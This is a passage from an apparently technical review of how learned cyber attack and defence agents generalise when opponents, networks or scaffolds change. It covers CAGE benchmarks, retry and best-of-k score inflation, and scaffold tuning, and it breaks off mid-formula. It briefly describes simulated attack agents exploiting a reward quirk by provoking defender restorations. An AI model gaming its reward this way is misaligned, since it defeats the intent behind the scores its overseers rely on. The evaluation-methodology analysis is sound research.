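The hybrid handled the slowed attackers without any retraining. Its score against the slow B-line improved by about 50%, as one would expect from an attacker that moves half as often, and it did about as well as before or slightly better against the slow Meander. But when King and colleagues shuffled the position of every host, the hybrid's total fell to −1,950.72, close to the roughly −1,999 scored by a defender that chooses its actions at random. The scores of the two agents without fixed places changed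 by less than 2%. The hybrid's defence therefore tolerated a change in the attacker's speed but not in the hosts' positions, so a successful test against a new opponent doesn't rule out overfitting to the network.

The team also trained graph agents against only one of the two attackers and tested them against both. Against the attacker they hadn't trained on, these agents did about as well as a hierarchical agent that Wolk and colleagues had evaluated. If that agent was Wolk and colleagues' own hierarchical contest entry, this is a modest standard, since the entry came 14th and lost 57.89 points to Meander over 100 steps.

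More surprisingly, the agent trained only on Meander did slightly worse against Meander than the agent trained on both attackers. King and colleagues conclude that the general agent's strategy was better than the specialist's. In MiniCAGE the specialist did better against Meander, losing 61.0 points while the general agent lost 79.2. The two experiments used different agents and different versions of the simulator, so it is hard to say which result is typical. Training against B-line, which heads straight for the critical server, may have given King and colleagues' general agent more practice protecting that server than Meander alone would have.

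Ramamurthy and Dhir trained graph agents on many randomly generated networks. To test new attack patterns, they retrained one version against B-line alone and tested it against Meander, where it scored −20.76 with a standard deviation (the typical spread between episodes) of 14.52. When trained against Meander and tested against B-line, it scored −15.93 with a standard deviation of 5.24. The same swaps in MiniCAGE produced much worse scores of −104.1 and −79.0.

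These results don't show how much worse the agent did because the attacker was new, since the paper gives no scores for these agents against the attackers they trained on. Another version of the agent, which had trained on both attackers, scored −41.78 against B-line on the standard CAGE 2 network, worse than the −15.93 of the version that had never faced B-line in training. Differences between the versions and their test conditions are evidently large enough to hide any effect of changing the opponent.

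The paper also contains evidence that a graph alone isn't enough. It includes seven graph agents by Nyberg and Johnson that trained only on Meander, and six of them lost 2.1 to 3.1 times as many points to B-line as to Meander. The seventh did slightly better against B-line, but its average is too noisy to show much (the standard deviation was 91). Part of the gap exists because B-line is the harder attacker in this set-up, since Ramamurthy and Dhir's agent that trained on both attackers also lost about twice as many points to B-line. The rest may be overfitting to Meander.

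Changing the host order gave a much clearer result. When Ramamurthy and Dhir shuffled the hosts, the Cardiff agents' average score fell from −13.23 to −699.13 against B-line and from −16.28 to −520.54 against Meander, while the scores of all the graph agents did not change. The graph design stops an agent from tying its strategy to a position in a list, but it doesn't stop the agent from learning that attackers always take the route its training attacker took.

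### Four attackers in CAGE 4

The fourth CAGE contest is harder to memorise because it generates a new network for every episode and the attacker chooses its actions partly at random. Five defence agents protect separate parts of the network. The top four entries relied on hand-written rules, and the best learned entry, King and colleagues' graph agents, came fifth.

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) splits the defender's job between two learned policies, one that investigates hosts and one that removes intruders from hosts or restores them. A master policy decides which of the two acts at each step. In one version, the master is a hand-written rule that cleans or restores if there are signs of compromise, such as malicious files, and otherwise investigates. In another, the master is also learned.

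Singh and colleagues tested these defenders against the contest's default attacker and three variants made by changing the probabilities in its table of actions. The scores are averages over 100 episodes of 500 steps.

| Attacker | Behaviour | Hand-written master | Learned master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Mixes fast and quiet scans, and mixes its two goals | −129.5 | −181.6 |
| Stealthy | Only quiet scans, which take 3 steps and raise an alert 25% of the time | −99.5 | −184.8 |
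| Aggressive | Only fast scans, which take 1 step and raise an alert 75% of the time | −118.2 | −207.7 |
| Impact | Goes only for the critical service | −173.2 | −278.8 |

The defender with the hand-written master did best against all four attackers, and it lost fewer points to the slower, stealthy attacker than to the default one. The ratio between its worst and best scores is about 1.7, well below the factor of five in MiniCAGE. But the scores include about 60 points, on average, that attackers gain in a part of the network nobody can defend, and without those points the ratio rises to almost 3. Some of the remaining difference comes from the scoring, since stopping the critical service can take 10 points off the score, while a user's failed attempt to reach a service takes off between 1 and 3.

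It is unclear whether these scores measure generalisation. Singh and colleagues introduce the test as a way to see how the defence carries over to other attacks, but they later describe some of the same scores as the result of training from scratch when comparing them with those of a fine-tuned defender. The defenders may therefore have trained against each attacker before being tested against it. If so, the table shows that the method works against four attackers, but not that a defender trained against one of them can stop the others.

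Their transfer experiment is more informative. The team trained both policies against the aggressive attacker, then tested them against the others. The recovery policy could be reused without changes. The investigation policy learned a different strategy for each attacker and needed a little more training. With that extra training and a newly trained master, the defender scored −162.5 against the stealthy attacker, while a defender trained from scratch scored −184.8. Against the default attacker, the transferred defender did slightly worse, scoring −186.2 compared with −181.6.

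Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the information each policy uses. The recovery policy responds to clear signs of compromise, and a malicious file calls for the same response whichever attacker left it. The investigation policy must choose where to look before there is clear evidence, so it depends on patterns of alerts, which differ between quiet and noisy attackers. The same explanation fits the other experiments. The Cardiff entry failed at guessing who was attacking, and the B-line specialists in MiniCAGE had probably learned where the next attack would come. Policies held up better when they responded to what had already happened on a machine.

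All four attackers share an underlying plan, and none changes its probabilities in response to the defender. Singh and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for future work.

### How far do the results apply to attack agents?

A fixed opponent becomes part of the environment for either side, so an attack agent could learn to depend on one defender's behaviour, just as a defence agent learns the route of the scripted attacker B-line.

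McFadden and colleagues also ran one experiment on the attack side, though with a static defence instead of an opponent. SQIRL is an agent that searches websites for SQL injection flaws, which let a visitor's input act as a command to the site's database. Some sites filter their input to prevent this. The team trained one group of agents on sites with and without filters, and another only on sites without them. On unfiltered test sites, the first group found 88.5% of the flaws and the second found 88.7%. On filtered sites, the first found 41.1% and the second 29.8%, with intervals that overlap slightly. The results on unfiltered sites therefore didn't show which group would do better on filtered ones.

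B-line's route gives an opponent more to memorise than the random checks of CyberBattleSim's built-in defender, so an attack agent trained in CyberBattleSim might lose less performance when its opponent changes than the MiniCAGE defenders did. CybORG's Restore script would give an attack agent more to exploit than CyberBattleSim's defender does.

A defence agent has to respond to whatever the attacker does, so a new attacker can quickly lead it into situations that never came up in training. An attack agent chooses its own route and can keep to a familiar one until the defender interferes. That could protect it from a new defender that mostly reacts late, but not from one that changes the network before the attack arrives, for instance by placing decoys or blocking traffic.

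The size of the defenders' failures is also a poor guide to how badly attack agents would fail. The Cardiff entry's score could get worse by 1,982% because penalties in CAGE 2 accumulate at every step and its normal score is close to 0. An attack agent scored by how often it reaches the critical server can't score below 0%. A drop from 90% to 45% would be a severe failure, but it would look small next to the defenders' percentages.

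All these defence agents learned from rewards in the simulator. Ramamurthy and Dhir's agents trained for two million steps. The results therefore apply most directly to attack agents that also learn in a cyber gym. An attack agent built on a language model learned most of its skills elsewhere and may never have trained against the defender.

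## What happens to attack agents when the defender changes?

Hardly any studies have directly measured how attack agents perform when the defender changes. A direct test would train an attack agent against one defender, freeze the agent and score it against a different defender. McDonald's thesis comes closest. Compared with a broadly trained attacker, one attacker in the thesis did slightly better against the frozen defender it had practised on and worse against a defender that acted at random. Other studies of attack agents add a defender, remove one or change the network at the same time, so their scores mix several effects.

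### CyberBattleSim attackers that meet a new defender

Kunz and colleagues produced an early set of attacker scores when they added a learning defender to CyberBattleSim. They trained each agent for 300,000 steps, in episodes of at most 2,000 steps, on a ten-machine practice network included with the simulator. The attackers learned with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and PPO. The researchers then saved the agents and played them against each other without further learning, typically for 25 episodes per pair.

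Some attackers trained on a network with no defender. One defender trained against an attacker that acted at random, and another trained jointly with a PPO attacker. The table shows the attacker's average total reward per episode, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Attacker | No defender | Defender trained against a random attacker | Defender trained jointly with a PPO attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
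| A2C, trained with no defender | 320.6 ± 34.1 | 127.1 ± 52.1 | 98.5 ± 22.6 |
| PPO, trained with no defender | 320.2 ± 31.5 | not reported | 137.8 ± 51.7 |
| PPO, trained jointly with the defender in the last column | 309.7 or 117.9 ± 11.6 | not reported | 96.4 ± 17.4 |

The A2C attacker lost about 60% of its score against one trained defender and almost 70% against the other. It trained without an opponent, so the drop isn't overfitting to one. Any attacker would lose some of its score to a defender that wipes machines and blocks traffic. An attacker that trained without a defender may lose more, but measuring the extra loss requires comparing it with an attacker that trained against the same defender.

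The jointly trained attacker is the only one in the study that trained against a learning defender, and there is no sign that this helped. It scored 96.4 against the defender it trained with, while the PPO attacker, trained without a defender, scored 137.8. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Kunz and colleagues suspect that the defender has a built-in advantage, because it sees every infected machine and the attacker has to pass through a few critical points. If so, even a well-trained attacker would have had little to exploit.

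The jointly trained attacker's score on an undefended network would help to show whether it had come to depend on its partner, but the paper gives conflicting figures. One table lists 309.7, another lists 117.9, and the text gives both 118 and 128. Both tables list the same score of 96.4 against the partner, so they appear to describe the same agents. If 309.7 is right, the attacker did about as well on an undefended network as the attackers trained on one, and joint training did not hurt its performance there. If 117.9 is right, it scored little more than a third as much as they did. It might then have learned to attack only under the conditions its partner created, or never have learned to attack well at all. The paper doesn't show which figure is right, so the result can't count as evidence for or against overfitting.

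Kunz and colleagues warn that training agents against each other may produce over-specialised agents, but their example is a defender. It did well against the PPO attacker it had trained on and poorly against an A2C attacker. They give no scores for this example. In the table, however, the defender that trained with a PPO attacker did better against the A2C attacker, which it held to 98.5, than against the separately trained PPO attacker, which it held to 137.8.

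The intervals in the table cover variation between episodes, not between training runs. An A2C attacker trained the same way on an undefended network scored 359 points in another of the team's experiments, 38 more than in the table. A difference of that size between two attackers could therefore come from the training run alone.

### When the defender ends the game early

A fixed defender can also make an attack agent look weaker than it is. Kunz and colleagues tested a defender that chose among its available actions at random. It broke the rule that 60% of the network must stay available, which ended episodes after an average of 140 steps instead of 2,000. The PPO attacker's score fell from 320.2 to 72.6, even though the defender had lost the game and received the 5,000-point penalty.

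The attacker collected 23% of its usual score in 7% of the usual time, so it was probably attacking about as well as before but had no time to finish. An attacker that acted at random scored 61.2 under the same conditions, so scores against this defender barely distinguish a trained attacker from an untrained one. The random defender also looks like better protection than either trained defender if judged only by the attacker's score.

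The same rule spoiled the team's first attempt at joint training. The inexperienced defender kept breaking the availability rule, which reset the network each time, so the attacker never got far enough to learn the later stages of an attack. It scored 6 points both against the defender it trained with and on an undefended network, about a tenth of what the random attacker had scored against the random defender. Kunz and colleagues then let episodes continue after a violation, while still applying the penalty, and the attacker scored 96.4 against its training partner. An attacker trained against a scripted defender with a similar flaw could fail for the same reason.

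### A hybrid attacker and one frozen defender

In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) report much higher success rates with an attack agent that combines a language model and reinforcement learning. In the CAGE 4 network, the language model acts as a planner, naming a target and a type of action every 20 steps or after a failed action. A smaller neural network, the controller, then chooses one of ten actions at each step. The language model stays fixed, while the controller learns through PPO. The controller's reward is the negative of the defender's reward, plus bonuses such as 5 points for taking over a machine and 1 point for following the planner's intent.

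The defender is H-MARL Expert, the version of Singh and colleagues' defence in which a hand-written rule decides when to investigate and when to restore. Shaikh and colleagues say they use it in all their experiments and name no other defender for training, so the controller appears to have trained and been tested against the same frozen opponent. Each run trained for at least 20,000 episodes before it could stop early, and the team chose its training settings in preliminary experiments on CAGE 4.

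Across 200 test episodes, the agent took over at least one machine every time with the small general-purpose model Qwen3-1.7B as its planner, and 94% of the time with Foundation-Sec-8B, a model specialised in security. On their own, the two models succeeded in 1% and 6.5% of episodes, respectively. QwQ-32B, the best of the 14 language models tested alone, reached 30%. The controller without a planner scored 0% because it settled on repeating one scouting action.

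These results support the claim that the planner helped the controller learn, since the controller failed without one. However, Shaikh and colleagues note that they designed the rewards for the combined agent and did not adjust them for the controller alone. The comparison with the language models is less fair, because they had never trained in CAGE 4, while the combined agent had played thousands of episodes there. Some of the combined agent's advantage must come from knowing the simulator, and some may come from knowing the defender. The experiment used only one defender, so it cannot separate the two.

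Even a second defender might not have revealed overfitting, because the success measure is easy to satisfy. An episode counts as a success once the attacker has taken over one machine through its own exploit. H-MARL Expert restores a machine after it finds malicious files there, and by then the attacker may already have succeeded. Any other defender that reacts after the fact could be too late to protect the first machine as well. A success rate of 100% also leaves no room to show that one defender is easier to beat than another.

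One version of the agent wrote notes to itself after each episode and read them before the next. It succeeded in 199 of 200 episodes but made only 541 attempts (2.7 per episode) to exploit a machine, escalate its access or disrupt a service. Carrying an attack through on a single new machine takes at least three such actions, so in many episodes this version can't have done much beyond its first success. The version without notes had nearly the same success rate but made almost 18 attempts per episode.

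Shaikh and colleagues call their defender adaptive, but it reacts the same way throughout training and testing. They leave tests against other defender policies to future work.

The reward may also have encouraged the controller to exploit a quirk of the simulator. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that CAGE 4 deducts one point from the defence team for every order to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the reward tables in its documentation. Against the contest's default attacker, this penalty accounts for 27.3% of the points H-MARL Expert loses. The controller's reward includes the negative of the defender's, so it could gain points by provoking restorations, as McDonald's attackers did. This would gain it few points against a defender that restores machines less readily, but nobody has checked whether the controller learned to do it.

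### One attack method, several defenders

*Trident* reports scores for one attack method against five defenders, four in CAGE 4 and one in Cyberwheel. Each CAGE 4 defender scored between 717 and 1,881 points lower against this method than against the default scripted attacker. The Cyberwheel defender's score fell from 4,574.59 to 35.70.

This is the broadest comparison of attacker scores across defenders, but its table has only one entry per defender for the method as a whole. The table therefore doesn't show whether a single finished attack policy met all five defenders or the method built a separate policy for each. In the second case, the entries would come from five specialized policies, each of which had faced only its own defender.

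Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker called Wrecker by hand in Trident's format for describing attack policies, without automatic search or a language model. It has the same actions as the default CAGE 4 attacker, but it takes full control of machines faster and returns more often to machines it already controls to disrupt services. KEEP, King and colleagues' defender, which represents the network as a graph, scored −187.32 against the default attacker and −1,115.65 against Wrecker. H-MARL Expert's score fell from −136.43 to −842.76.

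H-MARL Expert and KEEP both lost about six times as many points to Wrecker as to the default attacker, though nobody had trained Wrecker against either of them. Wrecker did this by spending more time on the two actions that directly reduce the defender's score. High scores against several CAGE 4 defenders may therefore reflect a weakness the defenders share rather than fitting to one defender's habits. Trident's method did hardly better than Wrecker against H-MARL Expert, pushing the score to −849.85. Against KEEP, the graph defender, it pushed the score to −2,083.68, almost 1,000 points lower than Wrecker did. The extra damage could come from fitting KEEP's habits or from a better general strategy. The Wrecker and Trident teams ran separate tests, but their scores for the default attacker differ by only 4 points for H-MARL Expert and 15 for KEEP.

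*No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) compares two designs for attack agents, each with a planner and an executor. In one design, both parts are trained with reinforcement learning, and in the other, both are language models. The paper tests the designs against expert defenders in CAGE 4 and in Cyberwheel at two network sizes, for a total of 18 configurations. The design that did better in CAGE 4 did worse in Cyberwheel.

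That reversal is a good reason not to rank attack agents from a single test, but it doesn't show the effect of changing the defender, because the network and the rules changed too. The defenders' options also differ. According to *The MAL Simulator*, a Cyberwheel defender can only add and remove decoys, while CAGE 4 defenders can also restore machines and block traffic. An attacker that loses its foothold every few minutes needs different skills from one that mainly has to recognise decoys.

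The MAL Simulator team trained an attacker and several defenders in separate case studies before pairing them. The attacker reached its targets at a lower cost than the search methods the team compared it with, including on versions of the network it had not trained on. The team reports the pairing as a loss for the defenders. Showing how the defenders affected the attacker would require comparing its costs with and without each defender.

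### Attack agents on changed networks

Researchers have tested attack agents more carefully on networks the agents had not seen. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) used NetSecGame, a simulated company network in which the attacker starts on a random office machine and has to find a server with valuable data and copy the data out. They made six versions of the network that differed only in machine addresses, trained the agents on five, and tested them on the sixth.

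Changing the addresses broke agents whose decisions depended on particular ones. An agent that replaced each address with a description, such as a machine under its control with a certain service running, transferred much better. Two agents used meta-learning, which trains a policy to adapt after a little practice. With 150 practice episodes on the new network before the test, they recovered part of the loss. Agents built on a language model had the highest success rate on the new addresses, but they sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions.

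Even a language model that hadn't trained on any of the versions may have been sensitive to the addresses. It needed about 17 useful actions per successful episode in one version and about 9 in another. The team collected these runs to train another agent, so they aren't a controlled comparison, and chance may explain some of the difference.

Ondřej and colleagues ran these experiments without an active defender, leaving NetSecGame's address-blocking action switched off. The study still isolates a single change, as a test of a new defender would have to. Its meta-learning agents also suggest a useful variation on such a test, in which the attacker gets a fixed number of practice episodes against the new defender before being scored.

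Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* that an attack agent could cope with changes to the network. They trained the agent in a simulator built from recordings of a network of virtual machines, then ran it on four altered versions of that network. They scrambled the addresses in one version and the machines' names and order of discovery in another. In the other two, they added and removed machines or moved important machines to different parts of the network. The agent completed its attack in all 40 runs, 10 per version. The team had kept the weaknesses on the machines along the attack route and the connections between them, so the learned sequence of actions still worked.

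An earlier version of the agent had failed on such changes because it observed details of each machine. The new version observed only which kinds of action were possible. This is also its main limitation, because the agent couldn't choose a target and ran each action from every machine it controlled towards every destination it could reach. Li and colleagues describe no defender in these tests. An untargeted attack would probably raise more alarms than a targeted one, so the design that made the agent robust to a new network could make it easier for a defender to stop.

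### Scores hidden inside game solvers

Some researchers already compute tables of attackers against defenders, but they use them to train new policies. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) uses the double-oracle method, which builds up a pool of policies for each side, like the methods that Bighashdel and colleagues survey. In each round, each side trains a new policy against the opponent's part of an equilibrium, a pair of policy mixtures from which neither side gains by switching. *CyGym* (2025) uses a similar method and allows the first policies to be hand-written rules or random behaviour.

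If the table starts with one scripted defender, the first trained attacker is specialized to that script. Later rounds add defenders it never trained on, so its scores against them measure how well it transfers. After the first round, new attackers usually train against a mixture of defenders, so relying on one defender's patterns helps them less.

Those scores may not be reliable enough to reuse. Lanier and colleagues point out that each entry in the table requires many simulator runs, so the total number of runs grows with the number of attackers times the number of defenders. Their method simulates the entries most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicts the rest with a model. An attacker that does well only against a weak script would probably drop out of the equilibrium once better defenders were added. The method would then probably simulate few of that attacker's remaining matches,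 so the scores that reveal overfitting would be among the least accurate.

### The missing experiment

A controlled experiment would change only the defender and keep the network, the rules and the attacker's starting point the same. CAGE 4 would be a reasonable place to run it because the code and trained weights of two strong defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, are public. Researchers could add a script that restores any machine with an alert and another that restores machines at random, and reserve KEEP for the final test.

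The researchers would train five attackers in each of five conditions: against each of the other three defenders alone, against a random mixture of the three, and with no defender. They would then freeze all 25 attackers and score each one against all four defenders for 100 episodes per pair, or 10,000 test episodes in total. If each attacker trained for 20,000 episodes, the minimum in the study by Shaikh and colleagues, training would take 500,000 episodes, so the test would add only 2%. Testing an existing attacker on one more defender would take only 100 more episodes.

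As with the MiniCAGE defenders, the fair comparison is between agents that face the same opponent. If a_d is an attacker trained against d, and V(a, d) is the expected score as before, the cost of having trained against the wrong defender is

G(d → d′) = V(a_d′, d′) − V(a_d, d′)

Suppose an attacker trained on the restore script scores 90 against the script and 50 against H-MARL Expert. If an attacker trained on H-MARL Expert scores 55 against it, then training on the script accounts for only 5 points of the 40-point drop. The other 35 points are lost because H-MARL Expert is harder to beat. If the second attacker scores 85, training on the script accounts for 35 points. To make the same comparison for the held-back defender, the researchers would need to train another group of attackers against it, as a reference only.

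Attackers trained with no defender serve as a control. If they do as well against KEEP as attackers trained against the restore script, the script-trained attackers learned nothing from the script that carries over to KEEP. If the control attackers do better, the script-trained attackers learned habits that hurt them against KEEP.

An attacker's score should count what it achieved, such as how many machines it controlled and how often it disrupted a service. Using the negative of the defender's reward would be misleading, because that reward also includes a penalty for restoring machines. Against the default attacker, KEEP scores 50.9 points worse than H-MARL Expert, and Rice and colleagues trace 40.3 of those points to this penalty. An attacker scored this way would seem to do better against KEEP than against H-MARL Expert, even if it captured nothing more.

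Random variation is large enough to hide a small effect. Rice and colleagues found that two runs of the same KEEP policy, on the same 100 starting conditions, could differ by up to 14.9 points on average, because the policy chooses its actions partly at random and the contest's evaluation script doesn't fix those choices. When KEEP always took its most likely action, its score dropped from −187.32 to −552.22. An attacker trained against one of these modes would face a different defender if it met the other, even though both use the same policy.

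Results also vary between training runs. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from its published recipe, with some repairs, and three runs ended with average scores between −316.72 and −189.97. Attackers may vary as much, so one attacker per condition wouldn't be enough. The retrained defenders could also serve as opponents. An attacker that does well against one copy of KEEP and badly against another has learned quirks of a single training run. If it beats every copy but fails against H-MARL Expert, it has learned something about KEEP's general strategy.

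Software compatibility is one obstacle to testing an attack agent against a second defender. KEEP and H-MARL Expert depend on incompatible versions of the same software, so Rice and colleagues had to install each in its own container, an isolated environment with the software it needs. An attack agent would have to run in both containers, which takes a modest amount of engineering but is more work than changing a setting.

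## How do repeated attempts and tuning raise the score of an agent that was never trained on the defender?

An attack agent built on a language model can score higher against a scripted defender without being trained against it. The model's weights stay the same during the test, but the agent may get several attempts and carry notes from one to the next. Its developers may also revise its scaffold after watching it fail on the same range, or test several scaffolds and report the best one. Some of these gains depend on the defender being predictable. Others would appear against any defender, or would disappear if someone reran the test.

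### Plain retries

Suppose an agent has a probability p of succeeding in one attempt, and every attempt starts from a reset network with no memory of earlier attempts. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds on each independent attempt with probability p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 0.89. The repeated attempts don't make the agent better at attacking, and they would raise its score in the same way against a defender that acts at random.

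Evaluators have chosen very different values of k. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists how many attempts earlier tests allowed on capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string, the flag. Cybench allowed 3 attempts, and Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed 30. An agent with a 10% chance of solving each task on a single attempt would score 27% with 3 attempts and 96% with 30.

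A single attempt can also contain several tries. In *Capture the Flags* (2026), each model had five runs per task. Each run allowed up to three flag submissions and 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), so a model could submit up to 15 flags per task.

The formula holds for one task at a time. If an agent always solves 20% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is 0.2 after one attempt or ten. Real results lie between this case and the case where every task has the same p. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra four attempts at each of 262 reverse-engineering tasks, in which an agent works out what a program does without its original code. The model solved 191 tasks every time, 33 three times, 23 twice, 13 once and 2 never, so 88% of all attempts succeeded. If every task had the same 88% chance, the model would be expected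 to solve about 157 tasks all four times and would almost certainly solve each task at least once.

Applying the formula to an average success rate therefore overstates the effect of retries. On one group of C++ tasks in the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Cyber solved 17.2% with one attempt. The formula predicts 53% for four attempts, but the model solved 43.8%.

The attempt budget matters most for tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which included tasks from Cybench, one model had such mixed results on 39 of 79 tasks and another on 45.

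Counting an agent as successful if any of its k attempts works also assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* distinguishes between producing a correct solution and recognising one. Wei and colleagues argue that attackers can usually recognise success, because they can see whether they have gained access or found the hidden information. Retries are therefore more useful in hacking than in fields where an agent must guess which of its answers is right.

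### Notes between retries

An agent that remembers its failures can do better than plain retries if the defender doesn't change. In the three-route game, a script always guards route 1, and an attacker that picks a route at random succeeds 2/3 of the time. At least one of two independent random tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1/3)² = 8/9. An attacker that remembers a failure on route 1 picks another route the second time, so it always succeeds within two tries.

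If the guard picks a new route at random before each try, memory doesn't help, and both attackers reach 8/9. The extra 1/9 comes entirely from the script's predictability. This gain can be much larger when success is rare. For example, if a script leaves only one of ten routes open, an attacker that guesses at random succeeds within k tries with probability 1 − 0.9^k, while one that never repeats a failed route succeeds with probability k/10. After ten tries, these probabilities are 65% and 100%.

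Notes about one script can lower an attacker's success rate against another. If an attacker avoids route 1 because of its notes, and the evaluator switches to a script that guards route 2, the attacker chooses between routes 2 and 3 and succeeds half the time on its first try, compared with 2/3 of the time without notes.

Real agents don't always use what they remember. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small language models often repeat a call they have just seen fail, and that telling them in writing not to do so doesn't fix the problem. Wei and colleagues' agent also got stuck repeating the same command. Such an agent would gain less from notes than the three-route calculation suggests.

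Feedback on each attempt also affects the score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), let six models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. In one condition, the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other it learned only that the answer had arrived. Averaged over both conditions, repeated submissions raised the success rate by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath, which contains hard mathematics problems, and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions.

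On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On three of the other benchmarks, feedback did not significantly affect whether the model eventually succeeded. An attacker in a cyber range usually gets feedback, because it can see whether it has captured a machine.

These results don't show how much an agent gains from learning a defender's habits. The CAGE 4 experiment by Shaikh and colleagues doesn't either, because the agent succeeded almost every time with or without notes.

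### What eight GPU-hours bought

Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker with little money could improve an agent without outside help, such as a stronger model or human hints. The attacker had 8 hours on one H100, a processor for running AI models, which cost less than $36. The agent combined the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. The team used 36 tasks for testing and 54 others for development, all from InterCode CTF, a benchmark that draws on a competition for high school students. The agent solved 58% of the test tasks when it had one attempt at each, with at most 20 rounds of taking an action and seeing the result.

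The team then varied five things, which they call the adversary's degrees of freedom.

| Method | What changes | Works with only one attempt? | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The agent starts again with an empty memory | No | Up to 33 attempts in 8 GPU-hours | Success rises, but by less with each extra attempt |
| More rounds | The agent can act for longer in one attempt | Yes | 2.53 GPU-hours for 40 rounds | Gains stop at 40 rounds |
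| Prompt refinement | The agent adds advice from its last failure to the next attempt's prompt | No | Up to 15 attempts in 8 GPU-hours | The largest gain |
| Self-training | The team fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts | Yes | 7.1 GPU-hours, including the test | Better than the original model on the test tasks |
| Workflow refinement | The model rewrites its own scaffold | Yes | About 2 GPU-hours per revision | A better scaffold, with large swings along the way |

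Within the 8-hour budget, the success rate could rise by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 58% to above 81%, or at least eight more of the 36 tasks. But the baseline was a single attempt, so much of the increase may come from having more attempts.

In prompt refinement, the model wrote a short memo after each failure that gave its reasoning, one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. With the same number of attempts, this agent succeeded more often than one that started afresh each time, so it was learning between retries. Wei and colleagues conclude that a score based on plain retries can understate what an attacker could do.

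Self-training is the only one of the five methods that changes the model's weights, and it does so before the test. The team trained on just 33 successful attempts. Five passes through this data improved the model's results on the test tasks at every attempt limit. With ten passes, the model did better on its first attempt at the development tasks but worse when it had many attempts, because its attempts had become too similar for the extra ones to help as much.

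The gain from workflow refinement is harder to judge because Wei and colleagues report the best average score among all the scaffolds found so far. As the search continues, that score can rise by luck but never fall, even if every scaffold is equally good. They ran each scaffold five times, for a total of 180 attempts on the test tasks, so the standard error of each average is at most about 4 points. Luck could therefore explain a small rise but not a large one.

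The study tests attack agents on files and puzzles, with no defender that responds, so none of the gain can come from learning a defender's habits. If the network had a scripted defender, prompt refinement could produce notes about the script as easily as notes about the puzzle.

Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt in a stateful environment, where the attacker can't undo the effects of its earlier actions. One example is a login page that locks an account after several failures. This limit rules out repeated sampling and prompt refinement, so the attacker can only prepare beforehand or act for longer in its single attempt. In a non-stateful environment, the attacker can return to the start or work on identical copies, as with a program stored on the attacker's own computer.

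A cyber range keeps its state during an attempt, but a reset erases it. Resetting the range between attempts lets the attacker start over, as it could with a local puzzle but not on a real network.

### Tuning a scaffold on the same range

Developers can also learn from an agent's failures. Suppose they notice that the agent keeps losing machines because a script checks the network after every ten attacker actions. They might add a line to its prompt telling it to finish its work on each machine within nine actions. The agent would then do better against this script every time, but not against one that checks after every five actions.

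Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this kind of automatic tuning ("harness" means scaffold) on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks that are not attacks on defended networks. In each round, one agent read the records of earlier attempts, including whether they had passed the benchmark's tests, and rewrote the scaffold. After five rounds, the best scaffold solved 69.7% of the tasks per attempt, averaged over three models, compared with 67.6% for the original. The original scaffold solved 82.0% when it was given five attempts at each task and any attempt that passed the tests was kept.

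The team then tuned scaffolds on 45 tasks, chose among them using 10 more, and tested the best one on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after tuning. One model gained 1.2 points, another lost 1.4 and the third stayed the same.

Tuning did much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules an agent has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 points out of 100 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite the scaffold for each game, with the same budget of 2,000 actions. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Wang and colleagues think tuning helped because the games were difficult and unfamiliar and gave detailed feedback.

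A cyber range with a scripted defender may be more like these games than like Terminal-Bench. The agent has to work out how an unfamiliar network behaves, and it can see each machine it gains or loses. Tuning could therefore produce large gains, but those gains could be specific to one range and one defender. Wang and colleagues tuned for each game separately and did not test whether the scaffold from one game helped in another.

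### Picking the best of ten scaffolds

Even if tuning has no effect, choosing the best of several scaffolds raises the reported score. Suppose developers build ten scaffolds, each of which succeeds 30% of the time, and test each one ten times. Each scaffold has a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 80%. The best observed rate averages about 53%, so reporting it would overstate the agent's success by about 23 percentage points on average.

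With 100 runs per scaffold, the best rate would average about 37%, because the scores would vary less by chance. Testing more scaffolds raises the average best rate.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the more realistic case in which the candidates really do differ. Let e be the standard deviation of a candidate's measured score due to chance, and s the standard deviation of the candidates' true success rates. If the developers test K candidates and pick the best, the expected overstatement is

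(1 − h²) σ κ

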